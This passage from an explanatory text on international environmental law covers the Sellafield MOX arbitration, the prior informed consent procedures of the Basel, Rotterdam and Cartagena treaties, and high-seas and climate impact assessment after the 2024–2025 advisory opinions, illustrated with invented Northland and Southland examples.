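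Three arbitrators ruled on 2 July 2003. Ireland had chosen Gavan Griffith, Britain had chosen Lord Mustill, and Michael Reisman presided. Britain argued that Article 9 required it only to have a domestic system for handling requests. Griffith and Mustill disagreed, holding that a state must provide the information the article covers. Reisman sided with Britain on this point, partly because Article 9 sets a two-month deadline that no international arbitration could meet.

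Ireland nevertheless lost, because Reisman and Mustill held that none of the 14 categories fell within Article 9. Ireland had argued that the reports used to justify the plant concerned its discharges, because the plant could discharge nothing without those reports. The majority answered that this reasoning would cover anything that helped an activity to happen, however remotely. They found that Ireland had not shown that the information concerned the state of the sea or anything likely to harm it. They therefore did not decide whether commercial confidentiality justified the deletions, so the award gives little support to a government claiming a broad right to commercial secrecy.

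Griffith dissented. Britain had weighed economic benefits against radioactive discharges, and he thought disclosing only one side of that comparison would defeat the purpose of the exercise. He would have treated both reports as covered in full, then held a further hearing on whether confidentiality justified the deletions. He also argued that the treaty's precautionary principle required Britain to prove the absence of harm, and that the parties had barely argued the point about harm on which the majority relied.

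The arbitrators also disagreed about the Aarhus Convention, whose definition of environmental information expressly includes economic analyses used in environmental decisions. The majority refused to rely on the convention because neither state had ratified it. Britain called the inclusion of economic analyses new, but Griffith pointed to a British government paper that listed adding them to Britain's own rules among several "minor changes".

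The majority's view is reasonable for some of the categories, such as the number of employees, which reveals little about the sea. But a plant's maximum output and lifespan affect how much it can discharge, and the number of shipments affects the chance of an accident at sea. Griffith's approach handles these differences better because the government would have to justify what it withheld. The approach would also let competitors use environmental requests to seek business data, so the confidentiality exception would need to be applied carefully.

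### The end of the case and of the plant

The arbitrators appointed under the Convention on the Law of the Sea never decided the pollution claims. They suspended the case in June 2003 because European law might reserve the dispute for the European Court of Justice, but they left the 2001 order to cooperate in force. The European Commission then sued Ireland, and in May 2006 the Court held that Ireland had breached European law by taking the dispute to an outside tribunal. Ireland withdrew its claim in 2007, and the arbitrators closed the case in 2008.

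The plant was a commercial failure. Technical problems kept its output far below what was planned, and its owner, by then the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, announced its closure in August 2011. The Fukushima accident that March had put orders from its Japanese customers in doubt. The missing information had included capacity, sales and contracts. Full disclosure would have let outside experts test the forecasts, but it might not have changed the decision to approve the plant, since the government's consultants had seen the full figures.

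### What the secrecy clauses allow

The 2001 articles on prevention require the state of origin to send technical information to the affected state, but Article 14 makes an exception for secrets. Other treaties set different limits on what a state may withhold.

| Rule | What a state may withhold | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the 2001 articles | Information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or concerning intellectual property | Good-faith cooperation and as much information as possible in the circumstances |
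| Article 31 of the 1997 Watercourses Convention | Information vital to national defence or security | The same good-faith duty |
| Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention | Information protected by national law because its release would harm industrial or commercial secrecy or national security | No further duty in the clause itself, but the duties to assess and notify remain |
| 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons | Notice of accidents at any reactor, civil or military, that could cause a significant radioactive release across a border |

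Under Article 31, a government cannot withhold a factory's production data just because they are commercially valuable. Article 14, however, protects industrial secrets, and the International Law Commission notes that domestic law normally determines what counts as one. A state of origin could therefore widen the exception by changing its own law, but it would still have to cooperate in good faith.

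The Commission intended Article 14 as a "narrow exception" to the duties to inform other states and the public. The article does not excuse a government from assessing a project or from telling its neighbour that a risk exists. In the Commission's view, "as much information as possible" includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm the other state may suffer.

For the invented pesticide plant in Northland, this means the company could keep its production method and customer list secret. Northland would still have to tell Southland that an accident could release toxic gas, how far a dangerous cloud might travel and roughly how many people it could reach. It might also have to name the gas, because a description of the harm would be of little use to Southland's doctors if they didn't know which gas had caused it.

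The Espoo clause contains no such minimum, which makes it the easiest of the four to abuse. But an assessment that omitted the likely effects abroad would fail its main purpose, so a government could not reasonably use the clause to hide them. The Aarhus Convention is stricter about commercial secrets. Authorities must interpret its exceptions narrowly, and they cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

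The 1986 Convention, negotiated within months of the Chernobyl accident, deals with emergencies. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including one in a submarine. Its list of activities omits nuclear weapons, but Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have declared that they intend to report accidents involving weapons. A reporting state can supply some information in confidence, which restricts how the recipient uses it. Protective measures may depend on knowing what escaped and which way the wind is blowing, and a government can usually disclose both without revealing how a weapon or submarine works.

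### Who can check a claim of secrecy

The British government, which owned BNFL, ultimately decided what to publish about the Sellafield plant. Outside consultants advised it, but ministers had an interest in the company's commercial success as well as a duty to inform the public. Ireland could not tell from the published reports whether a deletion protected a real secret or hid a weak argument.

International courts can ask a state for evidence but may be unable to obtain it. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal and relied on what the ships had done. This approach is harder to apply in a dispute about a future risk, because there may be no events from which to infer what the missing evidence would show.

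A fact-finding commission might do better, because the Watercourses Convention obliges states to give it the information it needs and access to the site. But Article 31 applies to the whole treaty, so a government could still refuse to hand over defence secrets. The 2001 articles also provide for fact-finding, but have no special procedure for examining secret material. The International Law Commission acknowledges that Article 14 of the 2001 articles essentially relies on good faith.

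### Ways to share part of a secret

The United Nations report of the case describes the compromise that the OSPAR arbitrators worked out for their own hearing. Ireland's independent lawyers could read the full reports in The Hague after signing confidentiality undertakings, but could not copy them. Britain also wanted to forbid notes, but the tribunal allowed them provided the lawyers returned them for destruction after the hearing. The parties discussed some of the secret material in a brief closed session.

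The tribunal did not give this access to Gordon MacKerron, Ireland's expert witness, though it said it would reconsider if his exclusion made the case difficult to decide. Ireland's lawyers could therefore see the forecasts but could not discuss them with the person best able to judge them. Confidential review works better if the affected state can appoint a technical expert who has no ties to a competitor. The expert could tell that state whether the figures supported the conclusions without revealing the figures.

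A state could also give the data to a third party. Under the Euratom Treaty, Britain sent the European Commission data on the plant's radioactive waste in August 1996, and in February 1997 the Commission gave its opinion on the risk to other member states. With such a review, the affected state doesn't have to trust its neighbour's conclusions, but the reviewer still depends on the data it receives. The Commission's reassurance about accidents covered only those "of the type and magnitude considered" in the British data.

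The state of origin can also publish less precise information. In its public report, PA replaced larger deletions with boxes describing the missing material and the reason for removing it. It replaced some figures with words such as "significant" or "minor". The boxes at least showed readers what to challenge, but nobody can check "minor" against other evidence. A range, such as 10 to 20 shipments a year, would conceal the exact contracts but let a neighbour estimate the risk of an accident at sea. If shipping dates are sensitive for security reasons, the government could publish the annual range in advance and the dates only after the ships arrive.

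## Waste, pesticides and modified organisms: where the receiving state does have a veto

A government has much more control over a hazard that arrives as cargo than Ireland had over the plant at Sellafield, which it could object to but not stop. Three global treaties rely on *prior informed consent*, which means that the receiving state gets information about a hazardous import and can refuse it. The Basel Convention (1989) covers hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention (1998) covers chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol (2000) covers living organisms modified by biotechnology.

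### One shipment under the Basel Convention

In the 1980s companies in rich countries dumped hazardous waste in poorer ones, particularly in Africa. States adopted the Basel Convention in response, and it now has 191 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

Suppose a factory in Northland wants to send 200 tonnes of used lead-acid batteries by road through Southland to a smelter in Eastland. Under the treaty text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), Northland must send both countries, or make the factory send them, a written notice of the shipment and its possible effects on health and the environment. Eastland can agree, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information. Southland has 60 days to reply and can also refuse, unless it has told the other parties that it does not require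 consent for transit.

Northland may not let the lorries leave until it has confirmation of Eastland's written consent and of a contract between the factory and the smelter that requires environmentally sound management of the batteries. Each person who takes charge of the load must sign the movement document that travels with it. The smelter must report when the batteries arrive and again when it has finished processing them. If no report comes, Northland's authority or the factory must alert Eastland.

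If the smelter goes bankrupt while the lorries are on the road, Eastland informs Northland. The two countries then have 90 days, or another period they agree on, to find another safe way to dispose of the batteries. If they can't find one, Northland must ensure that the factory takes the batteries back.

A shipment is *illegal traffic*, which the parties regard as a crime, if it takes place without notice or consent, if its contents differ materially from its documents, or if the exporter obtained consent by fraud. If the factory had labelled the batteries as scrap plastic, Northland would have 30 days to make the factory take them back, or to take them back itself. If the smelter were at fault, Eastland would have to ensure their safe disposal.

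Northland needs Eastland's consent, and even with it must stop the export if it has reason to believe that the smelter will not handle the batteries safely. The Ban Amendment, in force since December 2019, prohibits exports of hazardous waste from the European Union, Liechtenstein and members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to all other countries. The amendment has 104 parties. It protects people whose government might accept dangerous waste for money, but it also prevents a poorer country with a good smelter from agreeing to such imports.

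The parties have also extended the consent procedure to certain plastic waste, typically mixed or dirty plastic, with effect from January 2021, and to all electrical and electronic waste, hazardous or not, with effect from January 2025. The Ban Amendment applies only to hazardous waste, so rich countries can still send non-hazardous plastic and electronic waste to poorer ones that consent.

### The Rotterdam Convention and the blocking of asbestos

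Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government makes a general decision about importing a chemical rather than deciding on each shipment. The procedure applies only to the more than 50 chemicals listed in the treaty's Annex III. A committee of experts can recommend a chemical for listing after at least two countries in different regions have banned or severely restricted it. A developing country can also propose listing a pesticide formulation that causes harm in local conditions, as Chad did with a form of fenthion used against crop-eating birds.

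FAO's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2005) gives each party nine months after a chemical is listed to say whether it accepts imports, refuses them or accepts them on conditions. A state that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every country and stop making it for its own market, so it cannot use the treaty to protect a local producer. Exporting states must ensure that their companies respect these decisions.

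If a state does not reply, exporters generally may not send it the chemical, but *National Implementation Of The International Prior Informed Consent Procedures Concerning Hazardous Chemicals* lists broad exceptions. Exports can continue if the state has registered the chemical, has used or imported it before without banning it, or explicitly consents. The restriction also lasts only one year. A country with too few officials to reply may therefore keep receiving a pesticide that its government has never properly considered.

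A government that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home has a separate duty to notify the importing state before the first export and then once a year, but it does not need consent. A country that mines asbestos and allows its use at home does not have to give this notice.

Listing requires consensus, so a single government can keep a chemical off the list. The best-known example is chrysotile, or white asbestos. It made up about 94 per cent of the asbestos used worldwide when governments first considered listing it, according to UN News (2006). The World Health Organization states that chrysotile causes several cancers. The Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* records that the expert committee recommended listing it in 2005 and that nine conferences between 2006 and 2023 failed to agree on doing so. A tenth conference also failed to agree in 2025.

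The states objecting to the listing of chrysotile have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). By 2017 the group consisted of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*). In 2025 Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). Kyrgyzstan, India, Belarus and Laos cited chrysotile's importance to their economies, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence.

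Any country can still ban chrysotile asbestos under its own law when other governments block its listing. But blocking the listing lets those governments avoid the duty to make their companies respect such bans, and it denies importing countries the official guidance that comes with a listing. For Russia and Kazakhstan, which export chrysotile, this amounts to a veto over the consent procedure. India's position is different because it mainly imports chrysotile and could consent to those imports after a listing.

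India's objection makes more sense if listing has effects beyond the treaty, as several governments argue it does, mostly for pesticides. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina complains that private certification bodies treat listing as a ban, which limits where its farmers can sell their crops. Supporters of listing responded with a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on pesticide prices or trade, according to the Rotterdam Convention's draft report of its 2025 meeting (2025). The study weakens the objection without disproving it, since an effect may be real but hard to measure.

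The 2025 conference listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and the form of fenthion that Chad had proposed. The listings took effect on 22 October 2025, and governments had until 21 July 2026 to send their import decisions, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III*. The conference postponed decisions on chrysotile, mercury and six entries for pesticides. The pesticides included chlorpyrifos, which governments had agreed days earlier to eliminate, with exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention.

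Before the 2023 conference, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a new annex for chemicals that governments could not agree to list in Annex III, though Mali later withdrew its support. A three-fourths majority could have added a chemical to the new annex, according to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023). The treaty amendment to create the annex also needed only a three-fourths majority, but it narrowly failed. Even if it had passed, it would have bound only the states that ratified it. The main exporters of chrysotile could have chosen not to ratify, so the annex might have had little effect on the asbestos trade.

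### Modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) requires the receiving state's consent before the first import of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The state must acknowledge the notification within 90 days of receiving it and, within 270 days, approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Time spent waiting for the exporter's information does not count towards the 270 days. The state must give reasons unless it consents without conditions.

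The receiving state's silence does not count as consent at either stage. Under British rules, for example, an exporter who has heard nothing after 270 days must send a reminder and wait another 60 days, and even then may not ship the organism without express consent.

The decision must rest on a risk assessment, which the receiving state can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. The Protocol allows the state to refuse the organism when scientific knowledge about the possible harm is incomplete, so the state does not have to prove that the organism would cause harm. In the River Uruguay case, by contrast, Argentina had to prove pollution.

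A lighter rule applies to modified crops for food, animal feed or processing, which make up much of the trade. A state that approves such a crop for domestic use, including sale, must tell the others through an online database within 15 days, but does not have to ask each importing state for consent. An importing state can require its own approval under national law, and a developing country without such a law can announce that it will assess the risks before the first import. An importing state's failure to communicate a decision counts as neither consent nor refusal.

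This makes the grain trade easier, but importing governments must watch the database and have rules ready. The distinction also depends on how people use the cargo. Maize imported as animal feed can still grow if it spills from a lorry or a farmer plants it.

| | Basel Convention | Rotterdam Convention | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiving state decides on | One shipment, or regular shipments of the same waste for up to 12 months | A listed chemical, from any country | The first import of an organism for release |
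| Time to reply | No deadline | Nine months | 270 days |
| If it does not reply | The shipment may not leave | Exports stop for a year, with broad exceptions | The import may not go ahead |

### Why a state can refuse a cargo but not a factory

The Lake Lanoux tribunal objected to a veto because it would let one state block activities on another's territory. Refusing a cargo does not usually have that effect. If Eastland turns down the batteries, the factory in Northland can keep running and either recycle them at home or look for another buyer.

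States could already close their borders to foreign goods. The preamble to the Basel Convention recognizes every state's "sovereign right to ban the entry or disposal" of foreign hazardous waste. The three treaties strengthen that right mainly by making the exporting state help enforce the receiving state's decision, which is valuable to a country with few customs officers.

A shipment has a destination, so it is also clear which state to ask for consent. Smoke from a chimney may reach several countries depending on the wind, and if each had a veto, one country could block the activity even if the others accepted it.

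The hazard's entry into the receiving state's territory does not explain the veto, because pollution enters it too. Suppose a chemical plant in Northland produces toxic sludge. To send the sludge by lorry to a treatment works in Southland, Northland needs Southland's written consent. If the plant proposes instead to discharge the sludge into a river that flows into Southland, Northland must consult Southland but does not need its consent. In both cases the sludge ends up in Southland, and Southland is equally easy to identify. The main difference is that a ban on the discharge might force the plant to close, while a ban on the lorries probably would not.

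That difference is one of degree. If the plant could treat the sludge itself at moderate cost, Southland could veto the discharge without closing the plant. Refusing imports can also threaten an activity abroad. A chrysotile mine that sells only to foreign customers would close if every importing state refused its product, although no single state could usually close it. The explanation therefore works best for activities such as running a nuclear reactor, which always carries some risk of an accident. It is weaker for pollution that a company could easily avoid, where the affected state has to rely on the duty to prevent significant harm.

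The treaties distinguish deliberate deliveries from accidental spread. If modified seed escapes from a field in Northland and may cause significant harm in Southland, Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol requires Northland to notify and consult Southland, but Northland did not need Southland's consent to plant the crop. Similarly, if a fire at Eastland's smelter threatened a neighbouring country, the Basel Convention would require Eastland to ensure that its neighbour was informed immediately, but the neighbour would have had no say in Eastland's decision to accept the batteries.

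### Consent in practice

The rules can fail, but nobody knows how much illegal trade there is. In 2025 governments asked the treaties' secretariat to keep working with other organizations to find out the extent of illegal trade in the chemicals covered by the Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions. At the same meetings, the International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, said that developed countries had illegally exported hazardous waste to Tunisia.

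Exporters can also avoid the consent procedure by claiming that their cargo is not waste. Some countries say that used electronics sent abroad for repair fall outside the Basel Convention, even though many soon stop working and remain in the importing country. Traders also pass off textile waste as donations. In 2025 the EU proposed adding "preparing for re-use" to the operations that the Convention controls, so that more of these shipments would need consent. Other governments feared that dishonest dealers would use the new category as cover, and the parties left it out pending further work.

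Importing governments do not always answer requests. Russia, supported by South Africa, Nigeria, Brazil, the Arab Group and others, proposed a 90-day deadline for replies under the Basel Convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (2025). The parties disagreed about whether this would solve the problem and postponed a decision. A deadline would help a recycler waiting for material, but a ministry with two or three staff might start approving shipments without reading the documents.

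An importing state's failure to reply is more dangerous under the Rotterdam Convention because the convention's exceptions can let exports continue. In 2025 the EU urged importing states to send their overdue decisions, and the conference agreed to emphasize submitting these decisions in its assistance to governments for 2026 to 2029.

An exporting state can choose to seek an importing state's consent before a chemical is listed, which gives the importing state a veto without requiring other states to agree. At the 2025 conference, a representative of one group of countries said that his region already sought explicit consent for chlorpyrifos exports to every country and that the system worked well, though this was an exporter's view of its own system. This approach offers little help with chrysotile as long as the countries that export it oppose even listing it.

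## The high seas and the climate: assessing harm that reaches everyone

Carbon dioxide from a power station spreads through the whole atmosphere and affects every country, as well as seas that belong to none. Duties designed for two neighbouring states are hard to apply to such harm.

A project on the high seas might ruin a cold-water reef without significantly harming any state. Climate change affects every state, but hardly any single project does significant harm on its own. In both cases, a government could argue that it owes nobody an assessment.

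The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that states must respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) found little concrete state practice behind the second part of this rule. Governments had mostly dealt with shared areas through treaties. The 2001 articles on prevention do not cover harm that affects only the high seas, and it was unclear which state could complain about such harm.

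### Assessment under the BBNJ Agreement

The BBNJ Agreement, also called the High Seas Treaty, fills part of this gap by protecting marine biodiversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction, which make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it took effect on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026).

Suppose a Northland company wants to moor a large floating fish farm 600 kilometres off Southland's coast, outside any state's waters. Article 30 requires Northland to screen the project if it may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, a phrase borrowed from the 1991 protocol on the Antarctic environment. Northland must also screen it if the effects are unknown or poorly understood, as they may be for a new kind of activity.

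Northland must carry out a full EIA if the screening gives it reasonable grounds to believe that the farm may cause substantial pollution or "significant and harmful changes" to the marine environment. If it decides that no EIA is needed, it must publish the information supporting that decision through the treaty's online clearing house. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views. Northland must consider any concerns but does not have to change its decision. The treaty's Scientific and Technical Body can also examine the concerns and make recommendations, which Northland must consider. Under customary law, by contrast, a state that screens out its own project may never have to disclose its reasons.

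If Northland carries out an EIA, it must notify the public and all states through the clearing house. They can comment on the scope of the study and again on the draft report, and Northland must consider and respond to substantive comments. States likely to be most affected, such as Southland, receive particular attention. The report must cover cumulative impacts, effects on national waters, reasonable alternatives and gaps in knowledge. The Scientific and Technical Body may also comment on the draft, and Northland must consider its comments before publishing the final report.

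Northland alone then decides whether the farm may go ahead. Under Article 34, it may authorize the farm only if it determines that it has made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure the farm can avoid significant adverse impacts. The Scientific and Technical Body cannot block the farm, and the conference of the parties can advise on the decision only if Northland asks.

This is harder to defend than the result in the Lake Lanoux case, where the tribunal refused Spain a veto because France was acting on its own territory. Northland has no territory on the high seas. The better justification is the practical one that Northland can license and inspect the company, while a conference of 100 governments would be a slow and political licensing authority. But this explains why Northland should administer the permit, not why its judgement should prevail over the scientists'.

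Once the farm is operating, Northland must monitor it and publish reports. If the farm causes significant harm that the EIA did not foresee, or the company breaks the conditions of its permit, Northland must review its decision, inform the other parties and require remedies or halt the activity, as appropriate. Other parties and the Scientific and Technical Body can raise concerns at this stage too.

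The BBNJ assessment rules have large exceptions. They do not apply to warships or other government vessels on non-commercial service. A state can also skip the procedure if it determines that an equivalent assessment has taken place under another treaty or body, which could matter for fishing and deep-sea mining. It can use its national procedure for a project in its own waters that may seriously affect the high seas, provided it publishes the results. The rules do not cover projects on land, where much of the pollution that reaches the high seas starts.

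### What the first conference has still to decide

The first Conference of the Parties will take place in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) records that the treaty had reached 100 parties by 23 September 2026.

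A preparatory commission held its last session in March and April 2026. Delegates agreed on many issues but not on the conference's rules of procedure, subsidiary bodies or financial rules (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2026)). UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) describes as a real advance the finished memorandum with the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries. Small island states complained at the close that negotiators had achieved less than was needed.

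The delay affects assessments. The duties to screen and assess already bind the parties, but the conference must still elect the members of the Scientific and Technical Body and settle its terms of reference. Until then, no scientific body can comment on a draft report or question a decision not to carry out an EIA. The rules of procedure also matter because, for example, a consensus requirement might let one member stop the body from criticizing a project.

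### The law of the sea opinion of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the first of three major opinions on climate change by international courts. A commission of small island states had asked what the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires. ITLOS (2024) concluded that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment. The Convention's rules on assessment can therefore apply to a coal-fired power station hundreds of kilometres inland.

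Article 206 of the Convention requires an assessment when a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea. The judges said this duty covers public and private projects, on land and at sea. An activity whose effects are insignificant "in isolation" also needs an assessment if it may do serious harm in combination with others.

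The state has some discretion in judging whether the threshold is met, but it must base its decision on facts and science, and the precautionary approach may narrow that discretion. The words "as far as practicable" in Article 206 make some allowance for states with fewer resources.

The opinion did not require a state to send a separate notice to every country its emissions might affect. Under Articles 205 and 206, the state must publish the results of its assessment or give them to international organizations, which should make them available to all states. This is a sensible substitute for individual notice when everyone is affected, but it gives no government a right to a reply.

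The judges described the standard of due diligence as "stringent" because emissions carry a high risk of serious and irreversible harm. They added that it can be even stricter for pollution that affects other states. States also have a continuous duty to cooperate, and joining the Paris Agreement on climate change does not discharge it. They must take a meaningful part in developing common rules, though they need not reach any particular result.

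### The Inter-American opinion of 2025

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) adopted its opinion, requested by Chile and Colombia, on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. The court approached climate change through human rights and recognized a right to a healthy climate. In *From Climate Science to Climate Justice*, the human rights organization CEJIL interprets the opinion as making climate considerations a mandatory part of EIAs.

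The Court linked this to a standard of "enhanced due diligence". States must assess climate risks thoroughly, use the best available science, monitor the effects continuously, supervise companies closely and strengthen international cooperation. The American Society of International Law notes that the Court also expected companies to carry out an environmental impact assessment before starting potentially harmful activities.

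On cumulative effects and notification, the Court could build on its 2017 opinion about the environment and human rights. It had said there that an EIA must consider the combined impact of existing and proposed projects, and that states must notify and consult other states that might suffer significant harm.

The 2025 opinion gives more attention to people's own procedural rights. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #3/2025* (2025) lists access to information, political participation and access to justice among them. These rights could help people whose government prefers not to challenge a polluting neighbour. But the Court's influence is mostly regional, and neither the United States nor Canada accepts its jurisdiction.

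### The International Court of Justice in July 2025

The International Court of Justice held that the customary duty of prevention protects the climate system, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. It also held that harm can be significant when it results from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if each state's share is hard to identify. Because the danger is well established, the Court too called the standard of due diligence "stringent".

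The Court was more cautious than the law of the sea tribunal about individual EIAs. It accepted that a state might reasonably assess emissions through general procedures covering many kinds of activity. But it considered it important that all states carry out EIAs for "particularly significant" individual projects, using the best available science. A project's EIA may also have to cover its downstream effects, which for an oil field could include emissions from burning the oil after it is sold.

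The Court kept the test of necessity for notification, but thought notice and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts on climate change. It gave the example of a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. This goes further than the Kyiv Protocol's weak rule on policies. A government planning to open its entire coastline to drilling might therefore have to consult other states before it selects any site. The Court did not say which states a government should consult, or when.

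States have no duty to conclude a new treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. The Court added that a state cannot present its contribution as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. According to IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026), all three courts relied mainly on the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and observed that "deep, rapid, and sustained" emissions cuts are necessary.

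### An oil field with a tiny share

Suppose Northland is considering an oil field that would operate for 20 years. World emissions are rounded to 50 billion tonnes a year, and the other figures are invented.

| Source | Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the oil | 80,000 | 0.00016% |
| Burning the oil, mostly abroad | 4,920,000 | 0.00984% |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 0.01% |

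Over its lifetime the field would account for 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes, that would warm the planet by about 0.00005°C, which is too little to measure. But 10,000 such fields would produce as much as the whole world emits now, and each operator could truthfully say that its own field made no measurable difference. The courts therefore looked at the accumulated harm and asked whether a project adds meaningfully to a danger that is already significant, even if it would be harmless without other emissions.

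Whether the field needs a climate assessment can depend on which emissions Northland counts. If its law requires an assessment only above 100,000 tonnes a year, the field falls below the threshold when officials count extraction alone, but exceeds it almost fifty times over when they include burning the oil. International law sets no such figure, so national thresholds matter a great deal.

Northland might object that other producers would supply the oil if it did not, a claim that an assessment can test. If economists estimate that other producers would replace 60 per cent of the oil, approving the field would still add about 2 million tonnes a year. The assessment could also compare a smaller field, or electric power for the platform. Electric power might avoid most of the 80,000 tonnes from extraction but would not reduce the much larger emissions from burning the oil.

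### Who answers for the damage

Whether Northland had a duty to assess the field does not depend on whether the field caused a particular flood. The law of the sea tribunal acknowledged that damage in one state would be difficult to trace to emissions from another, but said that this did not prevent the duty from applying. The International Court of Justice likewise treated failure to carry out an EIA as a wrongful act, whether or not damage results.

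As with any private plant, the wrongful act would be Northland's own failure, such as granting a licence without due diligence, rather than the emissions themselves. Northland could not escape responsibility merely because other states had also contributed to climate change.

To obtain compensation, an injured state must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss. It must show that climate change contributed to the event, which scientific evidence can often establish, and then how far the damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states. The Court accepted neither the argument of some states that causation was impossible to prove for climate damage nor that of others that it should be presumed.

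Suppose humanity has emitted 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total when a storm made worse by climate change does €10 billion of damage in Southland. If a court divided the whole loss in proportion to emissions, the field's 100 million tonnes would account for about €330,000. The Court did not adopt this formula, and Southland would still have to prove that Northland had acted unlawfully. With so little to recover, a claim over a single project may not be worth bringing, and claimants are more likely to challenge a state's emissions policy as a whole.

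The Court also held that states have duties to the international community as a whole to protect the climate system from emissions, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. Even a state that has suffered no damage can therefore demand that another stop a breach, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. This partly answers the question that Brunnée and Schrijver raised about harm to areas that belong to no state. A claimant still needs a court with jurisdiction over the other state.

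### Is the duty unlimited, or merely a formality?

The International Court of Justice accepted general procedures for most activities and reserved individual EIAs for particularly significant ones. This answers much of the objection that a duty to assess cumulative harm has no clear limit. Every road, dairy farm and cement works adds to the total, and a ministry that studied each one separately would have little time to reduce emissions. Under the Court's approach, Northland could assess its farms together in a national plan and examine the oil field separately.

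The answer is incomplete because nobody has defined "particularly significant". ITLOS used broader language, requiring an assessment of any planned activity that may do serious harm through its emissions, "including cumulative effects". Read literally, this could cover quite small projects. The two opinions are easiest to reconcile if a collective assessment is enough for small sources, but neither court said so explicitly.

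The opposite criticism is that a government will add a page to its EIA reporting that the project produces 0.01 per cent of world emissions, and then approve it. Any project will look trivial when its emissions are compared with the world total. The opinions set no size above which a government must refuse a project.

It is more useful to compare the field's emissions with what the state itself has promised. Under the Paris Agreement each party sets national targets for its emissions, and the International Court of Justice said that these must reflect its highest possible ambition. If Northland has committed to cutting emissions by 2 million tonnes over the next five years, the 80,000 tonnes from extraction alone would cancel 4 per cent of that cut. But national targets generally do not cover emissions from exported oil burned abroad, so this comparison would miss most of the field's effect.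 An EIA therefore needs to report those emissions separately and explain how approving the field fits with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The government could still approve the field, but it would have to defend its decision with the relevant figures made public.

### Courts and governments since the opinions

National courts were already moving in the same direction. In June 2024, a month after the law of the sea opinion, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled by three to two that a local authority should have considered the emissions from burning the oil before approving wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. The judges relied on domestic EIA law, not the tribunal's opinion. A year later, the British government published guidance on assessing such emissions from offshore oil and gas projects.

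The European Court of Human Rights addressed the question in October 2025, in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Environmental groups and six individuals complained that Norway had awarded exploration licences in the Barents Sea in 2016 without fully assessing the climate effects of the oil that companies might find. The judges drew on all three climate opinions. They said that before a state authorizes production, it must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the oil abroad. It must also consider whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations, and consult the public while all options are still open.

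Norway nevertheless won the case. The judges accepted that the government could leave the full assessment until a company applied to start production. This avoids guessing at emissions from oil that nobody has found, but by then the company will have paid for exploration and the government will find it harder to refuse. The ruling makes it difficult for European governments to leave downstream emissions out of an EIA altogether, but lets them do the assessment late in the process.

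The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may provide more guidance. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked it for an opinion on states' climate obligations.

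## Do these procedures change projects?

Assessment, notice and consultation reduce danger only if a government or company then acts differently. It might abandon, relocate or redesign the project, or add monitoring, but it might also build the project as planned.

A change that follows consultation may have another cause. ENCE gave up its site on the River Uruguay while Argentine protesters were blocking the bridges, so the decision cannot be attributed to the treaty procedure alone. Three other disputes, over a canal, a gas pipeline and a dam, show more clearly what consultation can change.

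### The Bystroe canal

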